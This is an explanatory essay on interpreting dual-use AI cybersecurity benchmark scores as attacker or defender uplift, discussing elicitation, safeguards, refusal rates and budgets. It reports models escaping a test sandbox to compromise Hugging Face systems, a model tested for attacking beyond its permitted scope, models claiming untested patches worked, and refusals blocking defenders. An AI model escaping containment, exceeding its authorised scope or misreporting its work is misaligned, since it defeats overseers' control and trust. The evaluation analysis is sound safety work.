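# Reading one dual-use AI capability score as both offensive and defensive uplift

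## What it means to read one capability score for two sides

AI developers and government institutes test new models for skills that matter to security and publish the results as capability scores. A capability score is the share of test tasks that a model completes under stated conditions. Many of the skills behind these scores are dual-use, meaning that people need them for both harmful and legitimate work. For example, finding weaknesses in software can help an intruder break in or help the company that wrote the software fix them.

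A high score can therefore be read offensively, as evidence that the model helps attackers, or defensively, as evidence that it helps defenders. Both readings are claims about uplift, the change in what a particular actor can achieve with the model compared with the tools that actor already has. The score includes neither an actor nor a comparison with existing tools, so anyone who draws either conclusion has to get both from elsewhere.

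### One bug, from discovery to installed fix

Suppose many programs use the same software library to open image files. Each file begins with a header that gives the length of a row of pixels. The library reserves 1,024 bytes of memory for a row and then copies in as many bytes as the header specifies, because its author forgot to check that the row fits. A file whose header specifies 4,000 bytes makes the library write far past the end of the reserved space.

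That missing check is a vulnerability. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and American, British, Dutch and Japanese partners, defines the term as a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit. A researcher who feeds the oversized file to the library and sees it crash has a proof of concept, which is an input or script that demonstrates the vulnerability.

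An exploit is code that uses the vulnerability to do something an attacker wants, such as running the attacker's own program on the machine that opened the picture. CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerability reports, defines the word more broadly, as any software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, even if only to show that the vulnerability exists. The narrower sense is more useful for reading test results, because turning a crash into control of a machine can take a lot of work, and some crashes never lead to control.

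The defender's process is longer still. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* (CVD stands for coordinated vulnerability disclosure) divides it into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. For the image library, the researcher sends the crashing file to the maintainer. In a step called triage, the maintainer reproduces the crash, works out how serious it is, and decides whether to handle it before the other reports in her queue. She then writes a patch, a code change that removes the flaw, in this case by adding a single comparison between the row's length and the reserved space. She tests that ordinary pictures still open and, if she follows the advice of CISA and its partners, looks for the same kind of mistake elsewhere in the code. She then releases a new version and publishes an advisory.

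At that point a hospital server with last year's copy of the library is as exposed as before. CERT/CC separates a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it because the maintainer can repair the product, but somebody at the hospital has to install the repair. Remediation in the full sense covers writing, testing, releasing and installing the fix.

Suppose evaluators give a model 100 programs with known flaws of this kind, and count a task as complete when the model submits a file that crashes the program. The model completes 60 tasks and scores 60% (these numbers are also invented). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes a real test of roughly this form, CyberGym, which evaluates whether models can generate inputs that trigger known vulnerabilities in real software.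 Such a score covers only the production of the crashing file, which is one of the steps between the missing check and the hospital's updated server.

The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, agent software, budget and safeguard settings under which the evaluators ran the model. The effect can be large enough to mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that, for some models, outside parties built additional software around the model and apparently drew out stronger cyber capabilities than pre-release tests had measured.

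### The double reading in use

Bengio and colleagues use vulnerability discovery as an example of dual use. An AI capability that lets an attacker find vulnerabilities quickly also lets a defender find and patch them first. They therefore conclude that it is uncertain which side benefits more.

*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of leading AI developers, calls the use of language models in cybersecurity inherently dual-use because the skill of identifying a vulnerability can help an attacker exploit it or help a defender patch it first. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, Carter Musheno writes that AI may benefit cyber defense "with the right implementation" and argues that policy should let defenders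 deploy cyber-capable AI before attackers do.

All three statements are reasonable, but each goes beyond what a test of vulnerability discovery can support. In the case of "find and patch first," the test measured finding but not patching, and whether the hospital patches first also depends on how fast it installs updates. The offensive reading skips steps too. Bengio and colleagues point out that most cyber evaluations test isolated skills rather than a full attack. Results from tests in which the model can read a program's source code also do not reliably carry over to settings where an attacker cannot see it.

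### Three claims of rising strength

Between a score and either reading lie three claims, each harder to support than the one before it.

1. The skill claim: the model can do this kind of task under stated conditions.
2. The task claim: a given actor does a given task better with the model than with the tools already at hand.
3. The outcome claim: that actor's final result changes.

A benchmark is direct evidence for the skill claim, and where both sides need the skill in much the same form, it is evidence for both. A model that can produce the crashing image file can produce it for a thief or for the maintainer, provided that its safeguards treat the two alike. However, the score supports the claim only for tasks like those tested. Bengio and colleagues cite one AI system that placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a high-school-level security contest, but solved no challenges in PlaidCTF,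 a professional one. Newer models are stronger, but a reader still has to check how difficult the test was. The model may also have seen the test's solutions during training, in which case the score overstates its skill for both sides.

Testing the task claim requires a comparison, which a controlled trial, or "uplift study", is designed to provide. In the usual design, according to the Frontier Model Forum, researchers randomly assign people to work with AI assistance or with existing resources such as a search engine, then compare how well the two groups do. A high benchmark score does not guarantee that such a trial will find uplift, because an expert with good tools may already be able to find the flaw in an hour without the model, and a beginner may be unable to prompt the model as the evaluators did or to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones.

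A low score does not determine the trial's result either. Bengio and colleagues note that benchmarks can understate real-world risk when a model working alone fails at a point that a human could easily handle. A person using the model would get past that point and carry on, whether that person is the maintainer or the thief.

Evidence for the outcome claim has to measure the final result of the work. For an attacker, that result is a compromised system, stolen data or a ransom. For defenders, a usable measure comes from one of CERT/CC's goals for vulnerability response, which is to reduce the number of vulnerable instances as quickly as possible. A gain on one task may not change either result, because another stage is the bottleneck. In a hypothetical case where a vendor's engineers can fix eight bugs a month, a model that raises the number found from ten to forty leaves the number fixed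 at eight.

Field data on outcomes are hard to interpret even when they exist. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers use AI, but could not say whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks, since a rise in recorded attacks may also come from better detection. In the life sciences, studies that CSIS cites found different results for tasks and outcomes. Non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people using only the internet, while a 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no significant effect on completing multistage work. These were separate studies, so the contrast is only suggestive.

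Evidence about offense and defense can differ greatly, as an incident from July 2026 shows. OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that nobody had yet reported a general-purpose AI system conducting an end-to-end attack in the real world. The incident is much stronger evidence about offense than a benchmark score because the models themselves compromised real systems.

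On the defensive side, CSIS relays Hugging Face's statement that AI helped the company piece together a record of over 17,000 events from the intrusion within hours rather than days. That supports the claim that AI helps with this task, though it is the company's own account and has no comparison group. The task was reading logs after an intrusion, which is a different skill from breaking in, so an exploitation score would not have predicted the time saved.

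Developers' own risk thresholds mix the levels too. Each member firm of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework with thresholds for further assessment or added safeguards, and the consortium's report lists several of them. Amazon's threshold is whether a model gives a moderately skilled actor material uplift beyond other publicly available research or tools, which is a task claim that specifies the actor and the baseline. One of Meta's thresholds covers the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical vulnerabilities "before defenders can find and patch them". Deciding whether a model has crossed that threshold requires knowing how quickly defenders find and patch vulnerabilities. The Frontier Model Forum considers a single evaluation unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and recommends cumulative evidence instead.

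So a single score can support the skill claim for both attackers and defenders, but it leaves the other two claims open for both. Evidence for a stronger claim about one side also does not carry over to the other. For example, a trial showing that novices attack better with a model is not evidence about the maintainer's queue.

### The CSIS questions, asked of both sides

Musheno writes that "an impressive skill is not automatically a dangerous capability." CSIS explains the step from skill to outcome with a gate and a ladder. The gate is the point at which a specified harmful outcome becomes feasible for a specified actor, and the rungs of the ladder are the resources and expertise the actor needs to reach it. Almost every actor starts with some of these. A criminal group has money and infrastructure, and a state has much more. AI can add missing rungs, but how much this matters depends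 on which rungs the actor already had and which are still missing afterwards. The same model can therefore create very different levels of risk in the hands of a novice and a well-equipped organization.

CSIS uses this picture to derive six things an evaluation should establish: the harmful outcome and its threshold; the actor and the ladder that actor already has; the bottleneck the model removes or weakens; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the remaining human interventions and physical constraints; and whether the same capability may also strengthen the defense.

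Five of the six questions are about the attacker's situation. Only the last is about the defender, and a plain yes can answer it. The emphasis on attackers is natural in a guide to dangerous capabilities. But for any skill that both sides share, the answer to the last question will nearly always be yes, and that answer only restates the skill claim. Finding out whether a defender gains anything requires asking the first five questions about the defender too. The table does this for the image library, using invented answers.

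| Question | An attacker | A defender |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome? | Control of a machine that runs the old library | The fix in place on every machine that uses the library |
| Who, with what already? | A novice with public tools, or a gang with its own exploit writers | A lone volunteer maintainer, or a vendor with a security team |
| Which bottleneck does the model relieve? | Finding the flaw, or turning the crash into an exploit | Finding the flaw, judging the report, or writing the patch |
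| What changes? | Less expertise needed, more targets within reach | More code examined, less time from report to patch |
| What remains? | Getting the file opened on a machine worth attacking | Release, and installation by each administrator |

The defender's column covers several parties, which the yes-or-no question hides, and uplift for one can create extra work for another. CERT/CC distinguishes the finder of a vulnerability, the reporter, the vendor, the coordinator and the deployer who installs the fix, though one organization may play several of these roles. If a model speeds up the finder, the vendor receives more reports, and CERT/CC observes that the vendor's development team probably lacks the time to address every valid report as it comes in.

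Defenders may also be slower to adopt the model because they face a constraint that attackers do not. Bengio and colleagues point to the lack of standard quality assurance for AI tools, which makes adoption difficult in critical sectors where reliability is essential.

When the possible harm is severe, a developer has good reason to add safeguards based on an offensive skill claim, without waiting for a trial. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers did so in 2025, when tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the case for precaution does not justify weighing a defensive skill claim against an offensive one, because the size of either effect is undefined until someone specifies the actor, the baseline and the outcome.

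To draw a conclusion about either side from a score, an analyst therefore starts with what the test required of the model and how closely its conditions resemble those in which defenders work. The analyst then identifies the skills both sides share and the additional ones defenders need, including triage, repair, disclosure and installation. After that, the analyst considers each side's bottleneck and what the score means in terms of coverage and cost. The same steps apply in the life sciences to laboratory troubleshooting and pathogen characterization.

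## Establishing what the test asked the model to do

The tasks behind cyber scores differ so much that two models with the same percentage may have done quite different work. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. What did the evaluators give the model? Besides the program, it may have had the source code, a description of the bug, the bug's location or even the fix.
2. What did the model have to produce? It could be an answer to a puzzle, a file that crashes a program, or an exploit that takes control of one.
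3. What did the success check accept? The success check is the automatic or human test that decides whether a task counts as completed.
4. Which errors cost the model nothing?

The invented image-library test, with its 60% score, leaves the first and last questions partly open. If the evaluators told the model which function lacked the length check, the score is much weaker evidence of ability than if the model had to search the whole library. If the model could try a thousand files on each program, it could succeed after 999 failures, and the score would not show them. A real attacker or defender would still have to do any work the evaluators did for the model, unless someone else had already done it.

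### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag contest, teams score points by retrieving a secret string, the flag, that the organizers have hidden behind a weakness, usually one they planted. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests AI models on 40 of these puzzles from four competitions. The puzzles cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation, reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form) and a miscellaneous group. The fastest human team took two minutes on the easiest puzzle and almost 25 hours on the hardest.

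For each puzzle the model gets a short statement of the goal and some starter files, which may include the source code of the server it has to break into. It runs commands in an isolated environment until it submits an answer, and a program compares that answer with the flag. Mistakes along the way only use up time, and wrong answers may carry no penalty. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used a version that allowed three submissions per puzzle.

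A captured flag shows that the model got in, but it is poor evidence that the model diagnosed the flaw. Zhang and colleagues also split puzzles into intermediate questions. In their example, a login page has a flaw that lets a visitor skip the one-time password. GPT-4o failed the question of which file contained the flaw, but the next question revealed the file name, and the model went on to retrieve the flag. Scored only on the flag, the run would count as a success, but it does not show that the model could have succeeded without being given the file name.

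The defensive work closest to these puzzles is penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to find a way in and prove it. But puzzle solvers have an advantage, because the organizers guarantee that a way in exists. The model also never has to repair the login page or keep it running, because nobody depends on it.

### Reproducing a described vulnerability

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 1,507 real past vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects. In the main version, the model gets the source code from before the fix and a description of the bug's approximate location, type and cause, typically about 24 words long. It has to produce a proof of concept, which in this test is a single input. The median project has 387,491 lines of code, so finding the bug takes considerable searching even with the description.

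The success check runs the input on two versions of the program, one from before the fix and one from after it. Both contain sanitizers, which are checks that stop the program with an error report when it misuses memory. An input passes if it crashes the old version but not the new one. The oversized image file would pass because it crashes the old library and the repaired one rejects it.

This comparison cannot show which bug caused the crash. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, examined a full run by the model GLM-5.3, which passed 85.3% of the tasks. Of its 1,286 passing inputs, they judged that 89 triggered a different bug and that 10 gave too little evidence to decide. Counting only confirmed hits on the intended bug lowers the score to 78.8%. In one task, on the font library HarfBuzz, the model's file crashed a different part of the code from the one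 in the reference report, but it passed because the newer version also happened to fix that part.

The check also rejects some correct inputs, because an input that triggers the intended bug can crash both versions if the fix was incomplete. Ding and Wu judged that this happened with 20 of the 149 inputs that crashed both. A language model made many of these judgments and nobody has independently validated them, so the exact counts are provisional. Ding and Wu also found inconsistent materials in 22.4% of all tasks, including 110 in which the description and the patch concerned a different bug from the reference crash.

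Which of the two scores to use depends on the user's goal. Any bug may be enough for an intruder or for a researcher looking for new ones. A maintainer who has received a bug report wants to know whether that specific report is correct, so 78.8% is the better guide for her.

In the GLM-5.3 run, the model could try any number of inputs within four hours, and after each one the test reported whether the old version had crashed. The score depended only on the model's final choice.

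The test measures whether a model can validate a vulnerability report, which is valuable work for a defender. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability from a public report. The model does not have to judge how serious the bug is or write the fix, and the test covers only memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs. In a successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), the model has to find, demonstrate and patch bugs.

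### Turning a supplied bug into an exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts where CyberGym stops, giving the model an input that already triggers the bug. It also provides the source code and a description, but withholds the patch by default. The model has to turn the crash into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. The 898 tasks cover 520 bugs in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) and 193 in the Linux kernel.

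To succeed, the model must first capture a flag that only such code can reach. An AI agent then reads the record of the run and decides whether the model used the intended bug. This second requirement removes many apparent successes. Claude Mythos Preview, a research model from Anthropic, captured 226 flags but had 157 confirmed successes (17.5% of the tasks), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 and had 120 (13.4%). The judging looks reliable. On 58 runs that two of the researchers labeled by hand, one AI judge agreed with them every time and another agreed 56 times.

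The larger counts also matter for the offensive reading, because an attacker who targets one flaw but gets in through another has still broken in. Wang and colleagues prefer the smaller counts as their main measure, partly because a defender may want to know how dangerous one specific flaw is.

Both sets of counts come from runs in which common defenses were off and the models had one attempt per task, with a two-hour limit. When the researchers repeated the successful tasks with defenses on, Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21. Scores have risen since then. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports 42.4% on ExploitGym.

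Wang and colleagues suggest that defenders can use exploitation skill to assess severity and decide which bugs to patch first. A working exploit shows that a bug is serious under the tested conditions. But a maintainer deciding which patches can wait also needs to know which bugs can't be exploited, and the test gives credit only for working exploits. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early after concluding that a bug was not exploitable, and they got no credit whether or not they were right. Models solved 239 tasks across all the experiments. Some of the other bugs may be impossible to exploit, and the researchers did not have a known exploit for every task.

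### Graded steps of exploitation

A pass-or-fail check scores a model that almost completes an exploit the same as one that never reaches the bug. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) therefore awards 16 flags, grouped into five steps, on 41 bugs in V8. The table covers two of the models and gives the number of bugs on which each one reached each step.

| Step | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
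| Running the faulty code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggering the bug | 37 | 27 |
| Gaining some control inside the engine's protective sandbox | 35 | 13 |
| Gaining access to memory outside the sandbox | 21 | 2 |
| Running code of the model's choosing | 18 | 0 |

Defenders and attackers should read different rows. A maintainer usually needs only the capability in the second row to build a test that confirms a bug and later confirms its repair. An attacker who wants control of the machine needs the capability in the last row. The models are fairly close on the second row but far apart on the last.

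Lee and Brumley's runs left V8's usual defenses on, unlike ExploitGym's main runs, but they also gave the model the patch. To run the faulty code, the model mostly had to read what the developers had changed, and the researchers treat that step as a floor. This set-up resembles the days after a release, when an attacker can study the fix and target everyone who has not installed it. The result is relevant to how urgently defenders should install an update, but by then other people have already found, diagnosed and fixed the bug.

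A model can request grading any number of times and keeps every flag it has earned, and the main results combine the best of three runs. To earn a flag for control over memory or code, however, a submission has to work in three randomized rounds, so a single lucky success is not enough.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* says ExploitBench and ExploitGym revealed gaps between models that older, nearly saturated tests had hidden. OpenAI has since reported a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, so that benchmark can't distinguish between even stronger models.

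### Why offensive success certifies itself

*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) calls offensive success "self-certifying" because a captured flag, a crash or a working exploit is proof on its own. The model cannot guess a random flag, and a program that stops with a memory error must contain a memory bug. Evaluators can therefore check thousands of attempts with little effort, which helps explain why offensive tests have grown so quickly. Such an event proves that *some* flaw exists, as the two CyberGym scores show.

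Much of a defender's success depends on not leaving attackers another way in, not breaking features customers use, and not sending engineers after bugs that don't exist. No single event can prove that a defender has avoided these errors, and they hardly affect an offensive score.

False alarms are one such error. Suppose two models each crash 60 of 100 programs, but the first tries two files per program and the second tries 500. They get the same score, although the second would overwhelm a maintainer with false reports if it reported every attempt. A careful finder would run the files first and report only those that crash, which is easy for memory bugs because sanitizers detect them automatically. An access-control flaw, such as one that lets a user read someone else's records, often causes no crash, so somebody has to judge whether the program's behavior is wrong.

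Even real crashes have to be sorted, because not every crash is a distinct new vulnerability. In a separate experiment, CyberGym had GPT-5 search the latest versions of 431 projects without a description of any vulnerability. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, from which people confirmed 22 distinct new vulnerabilities by hand.

That search also illustrates the problem of missed bugs, since nobody knows how many the model left behind. Each task in CyberGym, ExploitGym and ExploitBench has a single target, so overlooking the program's other flaws doesn't lower the model's score. Missed flaws matter less to an attacker. In an example from Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, a file server has several unsafe ways to request a file, and the attacker needs only one of them while the defender has to close them all. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents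 to Hack*, add that attackers can spread cheap attempts over thousands of targets and profit from a low success rate. A real intruder's clumsy attempt can alert the people running the system, but none of the success checks described here penalizes that.

These tests never ask the model to repair a program, so they don't measure whether its patches would break working functions. A patch that stopped the image library from opening any pictures would prevent every crash, and only a test that also runs the library's ordinary functions would detect the damage.

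### Hints in the prompt and fixes in the training data

When a test gives the model a description of the bug, the score measures little of the model's ability to find bugs. In 2025, CyberGym tested GPT-4.1 with different amounts of information. The model reproduced 3.5% of the vulnerabilities with the source code alone, about 9% when it also had the description, and more still with a crash report or the patch. The 3.5% probably understates its ability to find bugs somewhat, because a model that finds a different, still unfixed bug crashes both the unpatched and patched versions, which counts as a failure. Later models are far stronger, so the gap may be a different size for them.

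The description makes the test unrealistic only for some jobs. A maintainer checking an incoming report has a description, and so does an attacker working from a public advisory. Someone looking for unknown flaws doesn't, so a score obtained with descriptions overstates how much the model would help attackers or defenders find them. FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, is closer to that work because it uses real systems without planted bugs or a set path. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, and no success on those in the top "Elite" class. Some of these challenges still involve known vulnerabilities, so the results don't measure discovery alone.

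A model may also get help from its training, because old bugs have published fixes that it may remember. CyberGym tested for this by comparing success rates on bugs disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff. It found no statistically significant difference for four models, but the later groups contained only 88 to 142 bugs, too few to rule out a moderate effect. GPT-4.1, for example, succeeded on 9.7% of the earlier bugs and 5.6% of the later ones.

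OpenAI had the same concern about its newer models and built a version of ExploitBench from vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on this version, compared with 100% on the original. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, compared with 78.5%. Memorization may account for part of the drop, but the new bugs may also be harder, and the two scores may be based on different steps.

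If a model passes the test by recalling known bugs, its score overstates its offensive and defensive ability on new bugs equally. With old software, recall helps attackers more than maintainers, because an attacker can use a remembered bug against a hospital server that was never updated, while the maintainer fixed that bug long ago.

The following table gives the most that a good score on each design supports.

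| Design | For attackers | For defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag (Cybench) | The model can find and use a weakness in a small system that certainly has one | The model can do similar parts of a penetration test |
| Reproduction (CyberGym) | The model can turn a bug description into a crash, though not necessarily into an attack | The model can help check whether a report of a memory bug is real |
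| Exploit from a supplied bug (ExploitGym) | The model can take control of some targets once someone has found the bug | A success shows that a bug is serious; a failure does not show that it is harmless |
| Graded steps (ExploitBench) | How far the model gets against users who have not installed a published fix | Lower steps: the model can build a test for a known bug. Upper steps: how urgent installation is |

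## Comparing test conditions with defenders' working conditions

Evaluators testing whether a model is dangerous try to get the best performance out of it. They switch off its safeguards, run it in specialist agent software, allow a large budget and let it try many times. If the model still can't break into a network, an attacker with fewer of these advantages probably can't use it to break in either. A failure under ordinary conditions would be weaker evidence, because a more determined attacker might spend more or write better prompts.

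Defenders usually want to know what they will get from the model on a normal working day. A test designed to find the most a model can do often overstates that. The gap between a test's settings and the settings in which someone uses the model is called an elicitation mismatch.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that evaluates advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute switches off some safety filters to assess maximum capability, and that the public does not get models in this form. When AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it ran a pre-release version in a simulation with the cyber classifiers off, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These classifiers block requests for help with attacks. The tests examined whether the model would attack targets outside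 its permitted scope, and active filters could have hidden that behavior. A hospital's security team using the released model has the filters on.

Even a permissive test only estimates the upper limit of what a model can do. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute stressed that this result showed the models' minimum capabilities. Better agent software, more money or a human helper might have enabled them to do more. A success therefore shows that an attack is possible under the tested conditions, while a failure is reassuring only about attackers who can't do better than the evaluators.

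### Safeguards and refusals

Developers restrain their models with system-level safeguards, such as classifiers that screen what users ask for, and with training that teaches the models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) acknowledges that the system-level safeguards can also block legitimate defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. The problem is hard to avoid because the maintainer of the image library and a thief may both ask for the same crashing file.

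Refusals lower the success rate that a user sees. Suppose the evaluators in the invented test switched off the safeguards, and the model crashed 60 of 100 programs. If the released model refuses a quarter of the tasks, regardless of difficulty, the user's success rate falls to 45%. Real refusals probably won't be spread so evenly. Someone who tests networks for a living makes more requests that look like attacks than someone who reviews code, so refusals would likely lower the network tester's success rate more.

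OpenAI's internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate, measures how often a model responds to requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login, instead of refusing them. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with extra training for security work, responded to 95.0% of the requests. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber responded to 57.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol with its normal safeguards responded to 1.5%.

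Under OpenAI's definition, these figures measure how often a model accepts requests, not how often it handles them correctly. *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend* (Montenegro, 2026), an analysis from the advisory firm Futurum, instead describes them as roughly 95% success on advanced offensive-security tasks, compared with 1.5% to 2% for standard models. The share of tasks a user completes is the share of requests the model accepts multiplied by the share of accepted requests it handles correctly. GPT-5.6 Sol accepts 1.5% of such requests, so its success rate can't exceed 1.5%, however skilled it is. GPT-5.6-Cyber accepts 95%, so its success rate could be anywhere from zero to 95%.

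Neither model did better on all of OpenAI's skill tests, so the difference between 1.5% and 95% is mostly a difference in willingness. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol at turning known bugs into exploits on ExploitGym, but did worse on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter, less detailed reports. On ExploitBench, Sol without system-level safeguards did best under the standard limit of 300 turns, and the gap between the two models narrowed at 600.

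### Who can get the safeguards removed

OpenAI reduces refusals for vetted users through Daybreak, which has two access tiers. Daybreak Blue is for general defensive work such as code review, malware analysis and patch checking. Daybreak Red is for authorized vulnerability research and security testing, and adds the specialized cyber models. The table shows the arrangement for some of the models in late 2026, according to OpenAI's help page.

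| Model | Without Daybreak | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization also has Red approval | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
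| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

Blue removes the system-level safeguards from GPT-5.6 Sol, but in a test of requests that resemble attacks, the model's completion rate rose only from 1.5% to 2.0%, because its training still leads it to refuse. Those requests were far more offensive than most defenders' work, so the figures don't show how much Blue helps with reviewing code or investigating a break-in.

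The volunteer who maintains the image library can apply for the Blue tier as an individual, but OpenAI currently gives Red only to approved businesses and enterprises, with a few exceptions. Blue doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, so she would use that model with its standard safeguards, while AISI tested it on Zero Energy without them. Even with the models Blue covers, she has to make sure reduced refusals are on for her request, because they are off by default. Some safeguards apply even in Red.

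Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, a Cyber Verification Program that lets security professionals do vulnerability research, penetration testing and red-teaming (simulating attacks) without certain safeguards. A score from a test with safeguards off is more relevant to people in such a program than to other defenders. Their working conditions still don't fully match the test's, because the program removes only some safeguards.

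### Agent software, money and time

A model in these tests works through a harness, the agent software that lets it read files, run commands and submit answers. *CyberGym-E2E*, which requires a model to find, demonstrate and patch a bug, compared harnesses under a limit of $10 and 90 minutes per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 10.6% of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on 5.4% in OpenHands, another harness. OpenHands often loaded entire files when the model needed only a few lines, which used up the budget and the model's context window (the text it can process at once).

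An ordinary security team may not have time to build a good harness. Anthropic gives qualifying customers' security teams the harness that it and its partners have used. It maps the code, starts several agents to search it, sorts their findings and writes reports. A team with this software works under conditions much closer to those of a test than a maintainer who pastes code into a chat window does.

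The cost limit can have an even larger effect. The table below shows the share of CyberGym-E2E tasks that three models completed under different cost limits, with each model running in its own developer's harness.

| Cost limit per task | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.4% | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| $2 | 2.0% | 8.1% | 11.9% |
| $5 | 11.0% | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| $10 | 19.2% | 20.7% | 22.6% |
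| None | 34.1% | not tested | not tested |

With a limit of $1 per task, Opus 4.5 almost never succeeded. It costs more per token (the short unit of text that developers charge by), so it could do less work for the same money, and even a $10 limit cut off more than half of its runs. Without a cost limit, it completed more than a third of the tasks. A defender with $1 to spend per task would therefore do better with one of the other two models, even though Opus 4.5 has the highest score in the table.

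The run without a cost limit still had a time limit of 90 minutes. Opus 4.5 completed 13.9% of tasks within 30 minutes, 23.2% within 60 and 34.1% within 90, so its completion rate showed no sign of levelling off. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a similar gap on a larger set of tasks, completing 37.9% with a limit of $10 per task and 62.6% without a cost limit.

Budgets also vary widely between tests by the same institution. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI measured one trend in cyber capability with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI allowed up to 100 million in an earlier simulated network called The Last Ones, and found that models kept making progress there as the budget grew. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million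 tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A bank can easily spend that to look for a way into its own network, but a volunteer may not be able to, at least not every time she changes her code.

Cost figures also go out of date quickly. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of $429 and 42.6 hours for the same job, so the price fell by more than half from one version to the next. A defender should treat the date of a budget figure as one of the test's conditions.

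### Repeated attempts and skilled operators

Some scores, called pass@k, give the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. This share can be much higher than the model's average success rate. On CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts on average but solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. For a defender who plans to run the model once, the average is the relevant figure.

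Someone who plans to retry failed tasks can't tell from the average success rate alone how much retrying will help. If two attempts at a task were independent, a model that succeeds 34.1% of the time would solve about 57% of tasks in two tries. CyberGym-E2E found that a second run raised Opus 4.5's total only to 41.2%, even though the researchers gave the model a summary of the failed attempt and an explanation of what had gone wrong. The second run therefore succeeded on only about 11% of the tasks the first had failed. Without such guidance, the model overwhelmingly failed again because it tended to repeat its mistakes. Each retry can also add a false report for a maintainer to check.

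Results also depend on who is using the model. A skilled engineer can correct mistakes that would stop a model working without help, as models do in many risk tests, while a beginner may believe false reports of success. In some of the failed CyberGym-E2E runs, the model's output described a patch as working although the model had not checked it. The benchmark's tests caught the error, but a user who trusts the output has no such check.

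The early users whom developers quote are often specialists. OpenAI's announcement quotes the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company, who writes that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished work in under a day that earlier models had not resolved after weeks. This is useful evidence about expert researchers with special access, but it offers little evidence about a hospital where one administrator handles security along with everything else.

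### Permission to act on live systems

In a simulation, a model can crash a server without interrupting anybody's work. Zero Energy had no real users and no security team responding to the attack. An engineer who tests her company's live network has to keep it running and stay within the systems she has permission to test. She may also get more refusals, because OpenAI gives penetration tests of production systems (those a business depends on) as an example of work that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses even without system-level safeguards.

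OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in controlled environments, without access to sensitive production systems or the open internet, and to monitor the agent. This advice is sensible, but defenders who follow it may give a model less freedom than evaluators do.

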